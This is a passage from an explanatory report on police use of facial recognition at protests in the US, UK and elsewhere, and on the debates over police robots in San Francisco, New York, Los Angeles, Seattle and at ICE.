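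That reply is plausible, because the software chosen for the new national service did far better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the software made no errors for any group. Outside that range, its accuracy differed between groups. At one very strict setting, it found 95% of Black men but 90% of Black women. NIST (2019) tested many companies' algorithms and found that those with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. The gap between groups depends heavily on which product a police force buys and how old it is.

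Live systems show the same tendency. When the National Physical Laboratory lowered the Corsight threshold to 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women was about one in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000, while no white volunteer set off a false alert. The laboratory judged the system unfair at that setting. At 55 it found no statistically significant difference, but the test produced only seven false alerts, too few to make detecting a difference likely. There was no consistent pattern in which groups the systems missed. NEC's software spotted Black women least often in the 2023 study, while Corsight's spotted white men least often in 2026.

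One likely cause is the training data. NIST explains that false match rates can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, for instance because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group. Grother presented an algorithm whose owner had set the threshold for an overall false match rate of about one in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

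### Masks, angles, distance and poor light

Face recognition works inside what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable conditions such as pose, lighting and sharpness. Outside it, software misses people and can also match the wrong ones. In Grother's data, both kinds of error rise as a head turns away from the camera. Very small faces are a particular problem. When he compared a 32-by-24-pixel image with a larger picture of a different person, the score was misleadingly high.

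Distance therefore limits what police can do with drone footage. From 60 metres, a drone with a strong zoom can capture a 110-pixel face, but that leaves only about 46 pixels between the eyes. The software in the London tests ignored faces with fewer than 60. In Cardiff, after the cameras failed in the heat and police fitted a replacement, the laboratory had to accept faces with as few as 40 to restore accuracy. From 120 metres, the same drone would capture about 23 pixels between the eyes, too few for either setting.

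Loosening such settings helped raise the share of volunteers spotted in the London footage from 85% to 89%, but Mansfield noted that some of the extra faces were of poor quality and more likely to match falsely.

Poor light mostly causes misses. According to NIST, the miss rate rises when pictures of dark-skinned people are underexposed, or when police don't adjust the camera for very tall or very short people. In Mansfield's study, glare on glasses and shadows over the eyes lowered the scores of correct matches. All five days of the study were bright, so the results don't show how well the system would work at an evening vigil.

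Masks are the biggest gap in the British figures. The 2023 study excluded photographs of masked volunteers and did not assess masks, and the 2026 test reused its video. A mask hides the nose, mouth and jaw, which leaves the software less to compare. After an earlier NIST test, Grother said people who obscure their faces with sunglasses and caps were the hardest to identify, according to MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* is a separate test for footage of people who aren't posing, and the conditions NIST lists include cameras more than 300 metres away and steep views from above.

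### What a human check adds

All these rates describe the software alone, before an officer or trained operator compares the two faces. That comparison can remove false matches, but if the software misses a wanted person, it sends no alert for anyone to check.

The best evidence on how well officers judge alerts is old. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six early live deployments from the control rooms. The system produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom they lost in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 had been wrongly matched and eight correctly. If all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught just over half of the known false alerts. The researchers also saw that officers tended to favour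 intervening.

Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. Part of the dispute was over which number to use. The headline figure of 81% inaccuracy is the share of alerts that nobody confirmed as correct, including those for the four people lost in the crowd. The error rate is much lower when measured against everyone who walked past. Mansfield's study puts the older software's false alert rate at about one in 1,000 in several of the force's trials. Both figures can be true, as the imagined march shows. With a false alert rate of one in 1,000 and the older software spotting 72% of listed people, that march would produce about 14 true alerts and 50 false ones.

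Newer software gives officers fewer false alerts, but the ones that remain may be harder to judge. The software has already searched thousands or millions of faces for the closest resemblance, so the officer has to judge a lookalike. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a match score so low that only a human could separate true matches from false ones. An investigator with a still from a march can spend hours comparing the faces and look for other evidence. An officer beside a moving crowd has to decide before the person walks away, and may learn that the alert was false only after stopping a demonstrator and asking for identification.

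## Where has facial recognition been used on demonstrators?

US immigration agents scanned protesters' faces with phones in Minneapolis in January 2026, and London police scanned people on their way to a march that May. London's police publish the number of faces, alerts and arrests each time they use live facial recognition, but most of what the public knows about the American scans comes from leaked manuals, court papers, photographs and people who say agents scanned them.

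### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents have carried Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning phone app, since May 2025. Journalists exposed it the following month, but DHS did not confirm that it existed until January 2026, when it listed the app in its inventory of AI uses, according to Mother Jones (2026). According to the inventory, the app uses technology from the Japanese company NEC and can also collect fingerprints and iris scans. By March, DHS had not published an error rate.

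The two published counts of the app's gallery may both be right. SAN's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* attributes its figure of 200 million to user manuals, and that figure may describe what an agent's search could reach in mid-2025. Bloomberg News's figure of more than 1.2 billion comes from later records, which may cover everything in the databases the app draws on. The galleries may also have grown.

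A larger gallery makes a false match more likely. At the illustrative rate of one false match in a billion comparisons, the chance of a false match rises from the 18% calculated earlier for a gallery of 200 million images to about 70% for 1.2 billion.

Illinois and Chicago, which are suing DHS over its immigration enforcement, say that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, or roughly 400 times a day since its launch. The total includes fingerprint scans as well as face scans, according to a Guardian article excerpted in beSpacific's *How ICE is using facial recognition in Minnesota*, and does not separate demonstrators from other people scanned.

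In 2023 a senior border official at New York's JFK airport told the reporter who later wrote the Mother Jones article that his agency stored citizens' data for no more than 12 hours. He was presumably talking about airport checks. When agents scan a citizen at a protest, DHS keeps the photograph for 15 years.

In October 2025, DHS removed from its website a Biden-era policy that set out privacy safeguards for facial recognition. It had not published a replacement by March.

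### Minneapolis, January 2026

The best evidence that agents used the app on protesters comes from Minneapolis, where DHS sent thousands of immigration agents early in 2026. *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* (The New York Times, 2026) describes images from local activist groups, including two photographs of agents in fatigues scanning protesters' faces with Mobile Fortify on their phones. In a video, agents tell people that they are recording them with facial recognition and will add their faces to a database. ICE agents told at least seven American citizens in one month that they were being recorded this way, according to activists and videos that the newspaper verified.

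The photographs do not show what the app returned, or whether agents acted on the result. The videos show only what agents told people, and agents who want observers to go home have a reason to exaggerate. But three current and former DHS officials told the newspaper anonymously that agents were using the department's tools to track citizens who had protested, as well as to find undocumented immigrants. DHS would not disclose its methods in Minneapolis, and called Mobile Fortify a "lawful law enforcement tool".

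The best-known case is that of Nicole Cleland, 56, who volunteers with a group that observes immigration agents. On 10 January she was driving behind an ICE agent in Richfield, next to Minneapolis, when he stopped, walked over and addressed her as Nicole, though they had never met. By her account, he said that he had facial recognition and that his body camera was on. He could also have got her name from her number plate, which weakens the case as evidence of a face scan.

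Three days later DHS emailed Cleland to say that it had revoked her Global Entry and airport security privileges, which let approved travellers pass through checks faster. It gave no reason. She has since signed a declaration in a lawsuit over ICE's treatment of observers.

Other people have made similar allegations. *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (Fischler, 2026), published in July, covers plaintiffs who say that DHS used technology to identify observers and then retaliated, for instance by cancelling the same travel benefits. Court records from Maine suggest one way this could happen. According to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026), the records show how ICE's data on its "subjects" can feed into border screening by CBP. Palantir, a data analytics company, supplies ICE's case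 management software. If an agent records an observer as a subject, the entry could therefore affect her the next time she travels, without anyone deciding to punish her. It is unproven whether this happened to Cleland.

The dispute over whether DHS keeps a database of protesters began with another recording from January. An agent in Maine filmed an observer and told her that DHS had "a nice little database" and that she was now "considered a domestic terrorist". The department denies keeping such a database, but Reuters has reported that an internal system records people who follow agents.

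The denial and the Reuters report could both be accurate. A system for logging people who follow or obstruct officers would contain many protesters' names even if nobody designed it as a list of protesters. No public document settles whether an agent can search that system, or the stored Mobile Fortify photographs, for people who attended a demonstration.

### Searches after the event

An FBI search is better documented because the resulting identification appeared in a federal criminal complaint over alleged property damage, according to Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*. Agents searched retrospectively for a suspect in that alleged offence by running facial recognition on still images from publicly posted protest videos.

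ICE also uses Clearview AI, which sells access to a searchable gallery of photographs copied from the open internet. The gallery held more than 50 billion images by June 2024. DHS reported in 2024 that it used Clearview in child exploitation investigations. ICE's $3.75 million contract with the company, from September 2025, extended that use to investigations of attacks on law enforcement.

A scuffle at a protest can easily lead to an accusation of that kind, so the contract gives agents a reason to search for faces from protest footage. Clearview says its work for the department focuses on child exploitation and cybercrime. Officials told the New York Times that ICE was using Clearview in Minnesota, but they did not link its use to any particular protester.

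### When the app gets it wrong

The only detailed public account of a wrong match in Minneapolis comes from Abdikafi Abdullahi, an Uber driver and US citizen. On 7 January, about a dozen agents surrounded his car while he was waiting for a fare at the city's airport. He refused to show identification and filmed them. An agent scanned his face, and Abdullahi says the app returned the profile of someone called "Ali". The agents tried again, failed to identify him and left. DHS declined to answer questions about the encounter.

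If an agent scans a marcher and accepts a wrong name like that, someone else is recorded as having attended and may never find out. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that the app's consequences fall unevenly by race and often escape scrutiny. That is plausible, since many older algorithms have higher false match rates for Black people, but outsiders cannot check it for this app until DHS publishes test results.

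### From federal agents to local police

The main change since Minneapolis is that DHS has begun to extend the technology to local police, who attend far more demonstrations than immigration agents do. CBP provided a first version of the app for state and local officers in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. After an officer photographed someone, the app displayed little more than an instruction to release the person or contact ICE, according to Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group. By February the app had disappeared from Google's app store, and it was unclear whether any police department was using it.

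Four months later, Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported a much larger plan. ICE intended to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, found that some officers already had it. Neither report describes local police using the app at a protest. If they did, officers assigned to protect marchers could also check the marchers' immigration status.

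In November 2025, Democratic senators asked ICE to suspend its use of facial recognition in American cities. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey and others announced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a bill to stop the scanning altogether. DHS still says the app is lawful.

### London's first protest deployment

The Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition in a protest operation on 16 May 2026. South Wales Police had already scanned people in 2018 at an arms fair in Cardiff that drew a demonstration, although some reports called the 2026 operation the first use at any British protest. The Cardiff scanning led to the *Bridges* court case.

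Eight months earlier, in September 2025, the Metropolitan Police had decided against using facial recognition at a similar event, the far-right activist Tommy Robinson's "Unite the Kingdom" march in London. The force had used the cameras weeks before at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Black Caribbean culture, and a member of the public asked why it had treated the two events differently. The force replied that it had no intelligence suggesting that individuals at the rally would threaten public safety. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, denied double standards and said that the force had never used the technology at a London protest, according to Jaffer's *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*.

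The rally turned violent, and officers made 24 arrests. When Robinson called another march for May 2026, more than 50 suspects from the first were still unidentified. This time, police also had intelligence that some people who might attend were likely to threaten public safety. Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman announced the facial recognition cameras in advance in a Metropolitan Police briefing, *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*. Police would place them in the borough of Camden, where marchers were likely to arrive, but away from the route and from where that day's two protests gathered.

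Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026) reported cameras at Euston and King's Cross railway stations. The Metropolitan Police's official log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists only King's Cross for that day. The table compares that entry with the same area on an ordinary Wednesday and with the 2026 carnival, for which it adds up the log's eight entries.

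| Deployment | Watchlist | Faces seen (estimate) | Alerts | Alerts per 10,000 faces | Arrests | Confirmed false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's Cross, 15 April | 17,798 | 26,343 | 8 | 3.0 | 7 | 1 |
| King's Cross, before the march, 16 May | 17,314 | 13,111 | 3 | 2.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, 30–31 August | about 18,700 | 292,747 | 221 | 7.5 | 129 | 1 |

The log records no confirmed true alerts at King's Cross on 16 May, although police arrested three people after three alerts. The columns for false and unconfirmed alerts also show zero, so the most likely explanation is a clerical error. An entry for Bromley in September has the same gap, with seven alerts and four arrests.

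The three arrests are weak evidence that the cameras dealt with the threat used to justify them. The log does not give the offences. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) described the targets as people suspected of posing risks linked to the march, but the watchlist was about the same size as on any other day, such as the day before, when the force used 17,550 names in Croydon. The march list therefore probably consisted mostly of people wanted for unrelated matters, perhaps with a few additions.

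The police list probably also left out the 50 unidentified suspects. Police compile their lists mainly from custody photographs, and images from street cameras are not accurate enough to use, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

The alert rate also gives no sign that the marchers included an unusual number of wanted people. People passing through King's Cross before the march set off slightly fewer alerts per face than people there on a Wednesday in April, though with only three alerts the difference means little. Police can reply that the announcement may have kept wanted people away, or that finding even one dangerous person would have justified the operation.

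The cameras scanned a minority of the marchers. Police estimated that about 60,000 people marched, so the 13,111 faces scanned would be about a fifth of the march even if they all belonged to marchers. King's Cross is a busy station, so some probably belonged to other travellers. Officers had made 43 arrests at the two protests by that evening, most of them evidently through ordinary policing.

Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, called the deployment a "frightening escalation" and argued that police already had the power to detain anyone using violence. The force replied that it had kept the cameras off the march itself. That made little difference to marchers who came by train through King's Cross, where police scanned their faces because of the protest. Other marchers could still arrive unscanned. Covering their faces was a less reliable way to avoid the cameras,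 because officers that day could also order people to remove face coverings.

### How accurate has London's system been?

London's system gave ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 after scanning more than 3 million faces, or about one in 300,000, according to the force's own figures. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the programme, told Reuters that no false alert had ever led to an arrest.

That is about 50 times better than the one in 6,000 that Mansfield measured for the force's software with a smaller watchlist. A stricter threshold would explain much of the gap, and the log lists the same setting, 0.64, for every deployment in 2026. The force cannot count the wanted people whom a strict threshold misses on a real street.

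### London's next cameras

The log runs to mid-October 2026 and lists no other event deployment that matches a protest. The other events appear to be football matches and the carnival. Police could still scan marchers under another label, since most deployments are logged as "crime hotspot" and some were at stations and squares that demonstrators use.

Fixed cameras will make that easier. In June the Metropolitan Police announced that it would introduce them across the West End and Soho by the end of the year and speed up the rollout across London from 2027. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes the trial on which the plan is modelled, held in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. Police mounted cameras on lamp posts and similar street furniture, watched the feeds remotely and sent officers to respond.

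More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras over 24 operations, and police made 173 arrests with one false alert. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, notes in *England* (2026) that the force had not released the full evaluation. The deployment log supports part of the claim, as it lists one confirmed false alert in Croydon between January and March.

The plan covers areas where demonstrators march. On 16 May the pro-Palestinian march went along Piccadilly, which borders Soho. The force says it turns the fixed cameras on only when officers are present and makes a new watchlist no more than 24 hours beforehand. Those rules would not stop it from using the cameras during a march. In the West End it could scan marchers without sending in equipment, as it had to do in Camden in May.

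In August, Big Brother Watch also objected to plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street. In April, the High Court had rejected the group's challenge to the force's policy. The government is working on a new law.

London officers are also testing a tool closer to the American one. According to Big Brother Watch, the force announced in November 2026 that 100 officers were trying out handheld facial recognition on the city's streets. The group objects that officers can scan people without consent. No public record shows an officer using the tool on a demonstrator.

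### Russia, India, Hong Kong and Iran

Russia provides the clearest case of police using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said officers told him the metro's cameras had recognised him, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that police had used the technology. No official record of the search emerged, so the finding rests on his testimony and the Russian government's failure to offer another explanation.

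In March 2020, India's home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that police had used facial recognition to identify more than 1,100 people after deadly riots in Delhi the month before. The riots had grown out of clashes over a new citizenship law. Shah said police had fed voter identity and driving licence data into the software, which means they searched for riot suspects in records that cover much of the law-abiding population. His figure does not show how many of those identified were convicted.

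The evidence from Hong Kong is much weaker. In August 2019 protesters cut down "smart" lamp posts because they feared that the posts contained facial recognition cameras. The government denied that they did. The incident is not evidence that police used the technology on protesters.

UN investigators reported in 2025 that Iranian authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university to find women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. Opposition to that rule had driven the mass protests of 2022, so going without a headscarf could itself be a protest, and the cameras could identify women who did so even when there was no march.

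## Have police used robots at demonstrations, and why have cities banned them and then changed course?

Police have rarely used ground robots at demonstrations. The one famous case was an emergency in July 2016, when a gunman attacked officers at a protest march in Dallas and police killed him with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. There is no well-documented American case of officers sending a robot among peaceful marchers. But cities have argued for years about police robots, mostly over what officers might do with them later. San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill, then reversed the decision a week later. New York police gave up a robot dog after a public outcry and later bought two.

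### Sieges, chemical accidents and suspicious packages

American bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and more widely since the early 2000s. Most of those machines ran on wheels or tracks. Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, can also climb stairs and open doors, and more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams now use it. Boston Dynamics said in Kelly's *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (2025) that police interest in Spot surged between 2023 and 2025, though most of its customers are still industrial, such as factories and utilities.

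Police mostly use Spot to deal with a single dangerous person or object. In 2022, police in St Petersburg, Florida, used one to check whether a man who had crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son was armed. In Massachusetts in 2024, one helped to assess a chemical accident at a middle school. That March, state police sent one into a building in Hyannis, where a man had taken his mother hostage and fired at officers. According to DroneXL (2026), the robot cleared the main floors and found him in the basement with a rifle, and he shot it three times. Officers then used tear gas and caught him. Houston police own three Spots and have used them more than 250 times, according to the school newspaper FHS Post.

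Four-legged robots also have weaknesses. CJTTEC notes that they may struggle when moving between surfaces, such as from dry pavement to sand, and that other robots may be faster over open ground. It adds that a poor connection limits how far away the operator can be. A Massachusetts trooper who operates a Spot told Kelly that its battery lasts about an hour and a half. That is longer than a drone's 20 to 30 minutes but shorter than most marches.

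### Dallas, and little else

The Dallas march on 7 July 2016 was a peaceful protest against the police killings of two Black men in Louisiana and Minnesota earlier that week. As it was ending, a gunman opened fire on police and killed five officers. Police cornered him in a college building. Government Fleet, a trade magazine, describes a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation. Officers then attached an explosive to the robot, steered it close to him and set off the charge.

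A CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2022) calls this the first known case of American police using a robot to kill, and Government Fleet cited a claim in December 2022 that it was still the only one. By the time police used the robot, the shooting had scattered the march and the man they targeted had just murdered five people, so the case is weak evidence of how police would use a robot against demonstrators. It does show how quickly police can repurpose a robot, since Dallas police turned a machine they had bought for bomb disposal into a weapon in one night, with explosives they already had. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

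Police also use bomb robots near demonstrations for their ordinary purpose, and hardly anyone objects to that. On 6 January 2021, while Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol, police bomb technicians a few blocks away used a robot on one of two pipe bombs left near the offices of the main political parties.

Patrol robots are closer to what protesters fear. In September 2021 a Singapore government agency tested two wheeled robots in a busy town centre, with cameras and software meant to spot minor offences. These included gathering in groups of more than five, which pandemic rules then banned. The purpose was public health, but the same software could also flag a group of protesters.

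Chinese police have put patrol robots on shopping streets, including a spherical model in Wenzhou in late 2024 and humanoid ones in Shenzhen in 2025. Much of the footage looks like publicity, and it doesn't show the robots at protests. Chinese censors suppress news of protests, so outsiders might not hear about it if police used robots at one. New York police tried a wheeled Knightscope robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. The US Secret Service had a Spot robot dog patrolling Donald Trump's Florida home, Mar-a-Lago, in 2024, according to ABC News' *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026). A robot guarding a politician's home could record a protest at the gate.

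Practical reasons probably explain much of why there are so few recorded uses of robots at demonstrations. From Spot's height, a camera in a dense crowd films mostly legs and backs, and people can block the robot's path, kick it or trip over it. A drone can show a commander the whole street. A robot would be more useful in a police line facing demonstrators, where it could carry a loudspeaker or a weapon. Some larger forces already own PackBots, tracked military robots that can handle weapons and have an audio system for talking to hostage-takers. Much of the political argument has been about this possible use.

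### San Francisco votes twice

San Francisco police acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017 without writing a rule on using them for force. They had to write one because AB 481, a California law, requires elected officials to approve a policy for military-style police equipment. Symon (2022) quotes the draft, which limited robots to listed situations, including training and criminal apprehensions. Supervisor Aaron Peskin tried to add a sentence barring robots from using force against anyone. The police deleted it and proposed allowing robots to use deadly force when someone's life was in imminent danger and that risk outweighed the other options.

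On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy 8 to 3, with Supervisors Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton voting against it. The board had added a condition that only the police chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise the use of a robot for deadly force.

The San Francisco Police Department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no robots equipped to kill and no plan to give them guns. In an extreme case, it said, a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building that held an armed person, or to "incapacitate or disorient" that person. The department classed such a charge as "intermediate" force, or as a higher category if it seriously injured or killed someone. An explosion planned as intermediate force could therefore turn out to be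 deadly force.

Chief William Scott argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that police needed a last resort. This is a serious argument, and Dallas is the obvious example to support it. If a gunman has killed five people and is still shooting, an officer who goes in after him may well be killed too.

Opponents had a week to respond because a San Francisco ordinance needs votes at two separate meetings, though the second is usually a formality. They rallied outside City Hall on 5 December. The next day the board explicitly banned deadly force by robots and sent the question back to committee.

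Accounts of that day's vote differ. Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported a unanimous vote for the ban. Campaigners put the result at 8 to 3 in Aaron Swartz Day's *Transcription & Video/Audio of “No Killer Robots” Press Conference* (2022), as did San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now*. The board may have voted separately on the ban and on the return to committee, which would explain both numbers, but the campaigners describe a single vote. Either way, most of the supervisors who had approved the policy a week earlier changed sides.

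Some supervisors said the public had not had enough time to discuss the idea before the first vote. Gordon Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Preston said in his press release, *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, that police had killed more people nationwide that year than in any other on record, and that the city should not give them new tools to do it. Symon's report on the reversal quotes an opposing complaint that the supervisors did not care whether officers' lives were at risk.

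The robots were the same on both dates, and none of these reasons depends on new facts about them. Only the number of people paying attention had changed. The reversal was a political judgement, and a mass shooting in the city could lead to a different one.

San Francisco's ban on police using robots for deadly force stays in effect until the Board of Supervisors replaces it, and the board doesn't appear to have voted since the ban to allow deadly force. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* limits officers to the uses it lists. The board reviews the policy every year and may vote on whether to renew it, so a majority could lift the ban without any change in state law. Police can still send a robot into a dangerous place ahead of officers.

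### Oakland drops a shotgun

Oakland, across the bay, had already had a smaller version of the same argument in autumn 2022, when police discussed their equipment policy with members of the city's civilian police commission. The Intercept reported that October that the police wanted the option of loading live shotgun rounds into a robot's disruptor, a device that bomb squads use to break up suspicious packages. The department then said it had discussed the idea but would not pursue it.

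The officials who oversee Oakland's police never had to vote, so the episode didn't lead to a ban like San Francisco's. It shows that a rule against "buying armed robots" would achieve little, because the robot and the disruptor were ordinary bomb-squad equipment and only the ammunition would have been different.

### New York and Los Angeles keep the dog

New York never banned robot dogs either. Its police began using a modified Spot, which they called Digidog, in 2020. Early the next year, videos spread of it at a Bronx home invasion and a Manhattan public housing block. Critics objected to its cost when city budgets were tight and to its place in a wider system of surveillance. The police ended the $94,000 lease in April 2021.

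Two years later, the police brought Digidog back. The new mayor, Eric Adams, a former police captain, said the city had given in to a few loud opponents and that he did not work that way. The police bought two robots with money from forfeited assets, which weakened the budget objection raised in 2021. No law prevented the purchase, because the 2021 decision had only ended a lease.

The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private charity that supports the city's police, offered to pay about $278,000 for a Spot robot dog. The city council postponed its decision in March 2023 after a noisy meeting. It accepted the donation in May by 8 votes to 4, according to USC Story Space, a University of Southern California project. A Black Lives Matter activist interviewed for the project feared that police would "mow you down" with an armed robot dog. The police had promised that the robot would carry no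 weapons or facial recognition and that only the SWAT team would use it, and the council asked for regular reports.

Those conditions address the activist's fear about weapons if the police keep to them, but they are less clear about protests. Los Angeles sends SWAT officers to serious disorder as well as to sieges, and a commander would decide whether a violent protest justifies bringing out the robot. *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 2026) mentions a much tamer documented use, a Los Angeles police video in which the robot picks up two imitation firearms.

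### The purchases of 2026

Seattle's bomb squad announced in November 2026 that it had a Spot, a four-legged robot. KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) reports that a federal emergency-management grant paid for it and that the city council approved the grant in April, after a review of privacy and security concerns. Some of the squad's other robots are nearly 20 years old. The new one weighs under 100 pounds and fits in a pickup truck, and an operator can control it from up to a mile away.

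The Seattle police bomb squad paid $360,000 for a Spot robot dog, and the police already want another. According to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026), they have not disclosed how often they have used the first, why they need a second or how they would pay for it. They say the robot can't carry weapons, makes no independent decisions with AI and has no facial recognition. Keeping it unarmed depends on the rules for its use, because an arm that can lift a bomb into a safe container can also carry one towards a person. The robot also has a 360-degree camera and a microphone, and police could later run facial recognition on saved video using a different computer.

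Prices have been similar in other cities. Wichita, Kansas, agreed to spend $650,000 on two robots, and police in Tampa, Florida, asked for $213,257 for one, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. A basic Spot starts at around $75,000 to $100,000, so most of the money pays for robotic arms, sensors and other additions.

The most disputed buyer is ICE. A government purchasing forecast published online on 27 August 2026 showed that the agency planned to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot robot dogs. Their stated purpose was "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might endanger staff. Popa (2026), in *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs*, reported that ICE planned to buy them without competition, through a simplified process for off-the-shelf goods. The forecast also listed an army base in Georgia as the place where the contract would be carried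 out, without explaining why.

ICE signed a contract within weeks. It is paying $1.3 million for four robots, or $325,000 each, the same price as Wichita's. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026) reports that a Connecticut firm, Radeco, is adding an arm, a thermal camera and explosives sensors, and that the adapted version is called Cerberus. ICE says the main user will be its investigations branch, which handles transnational crime, rather than the branch that carries out deportations. Terpstra (2026), in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*, gives tunnels at the Mexican border as an example of where the robots would go. Boston Dynamics says any suggestion that they will support detentions or deportations is false.

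Nothing published links the four robots to demonstrations. But "situational awareness" could include watching a hostile crowd, and CBP used the same phrase to explain its Predator flight over Minneapolis in 2020. The term "main user" also allows for other users. Boston Dynamics' terms require American police customers to publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start, according to WBUR (2026). If ICE publishes one, people can check whether it excludes protests.

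The sale itself led to protests. Demonstrators gathered outside Boston's Museum of Science on 19 September. Humphries (2026), who photographed them, reports that they feared surveillance, intimidation in public places and an agency with too little oversight. In a notice titled *Robodogs*, organisers called another rally for 20 October at the company's headquarters in Waltham, Massachusetts. A petition, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, asks the state to withdraw a $25 million tax credit from the company.

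The petition says that the robots can spy on innocent people, knock down doors and attack people with toxic irritants. The spying claim is plausible because the robots carry cameras. The irritant claim is harder to support, because the published equipment list doesn't include a dispenser and the company's terms forbid customers to weaponise the robots or use them to intimidate. The worry about ICE is better supported, since Kelly found that in 2025 the agency spent about $78,000 on a different robot, from the Canadian firm Icor, that can deploy smoke bombs.

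Nearly 300 Boston Dynamics employees, about a fifth of the staff, signed an internal petition against the sale, almost half of them anonymously. Amanda McMaster, then the interim chief executive, replied that the company stood by its decision and asked staff to accept it even if they disagreed. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the company had backed out of an earlier sale within days after employees objected to the use of flash-bang grenades.

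### Which arguments moved the votes

Officials and companies changed course fastest when weapons were involved. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their decision in a week, Oakland police dropped the idea of a robot-mounted shotgun almost as soon as the public heard of it, and Boston Dynamics gave up the flash-bang sale. When the robots were unarmed, opponents in Los Angeles, in Seattle and at Boston Dynamics lost.

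The main argument on the other side is officer safety, and Hyannis supports it well, because the gunman there shot a robot that a state grant could replace. The argument is weaker for armed robots. An officer steering one from a safe distance is not in danger and so cannot claim self-defence, which means the justification has to be a threat to other people nearby. Defenders of the San Francisco policy would reply that a gunman with hostages or a view of the street poses such a threat. The two sides disagree mainly about how often that happens, compared with the risk that police will start using armed robots in less desperate cases. Police in the United States are known to have killed only one person with a robot, which is too little evidence to measure either.

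Cost was one objection to New York's police robot in 2021, but outside funding has since weakened that argument. Los Angeles used a donation, New York later used forfeited assets, Seattle used a federal grant and Massachusetts used mainly state grants. A council member can't easily argue that a robot takes money from libraries if the city isn't paying for it. The outside money usually covers the purchase, but the city may still have to pay for training and repairs.

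Critics have made less headway with the argument that robots make militarised policing seem normal. Beryl Lipton of EFF told Kelly that calling the machine a dog puts an affectionate face on "another piece of police technology". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that overusing robots would dehumanise police in the public's eyes, though he supports using them in situations police have specified in writing beforehand. A council can write Calo's condition into a policy, but Lipton's objection is much harder to address with a rule.

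The decisions also covered different things, and the difference matters to anyone planning a march.

| Place | Decision | What it restricted | What police could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2022 | Supervisors reversed their approval | Deadly force by robot | Send robots in first to look around |
| Oakland, 2022 | Police dropped a proposal | Nothing by law | Use their bomb robot as before |
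| New York, 2021 | Police ended a lease | One machine | Use other robots, or get another Spot |
| Los Angeles, 2023 | Council accepted a donation | Weapons and facial recognition, by police promise | Use Spot on SWAT operations |
| Seattle, 2026 | Council approved a grant | Weapons and facial recognition, by police statement | Record video and sound |

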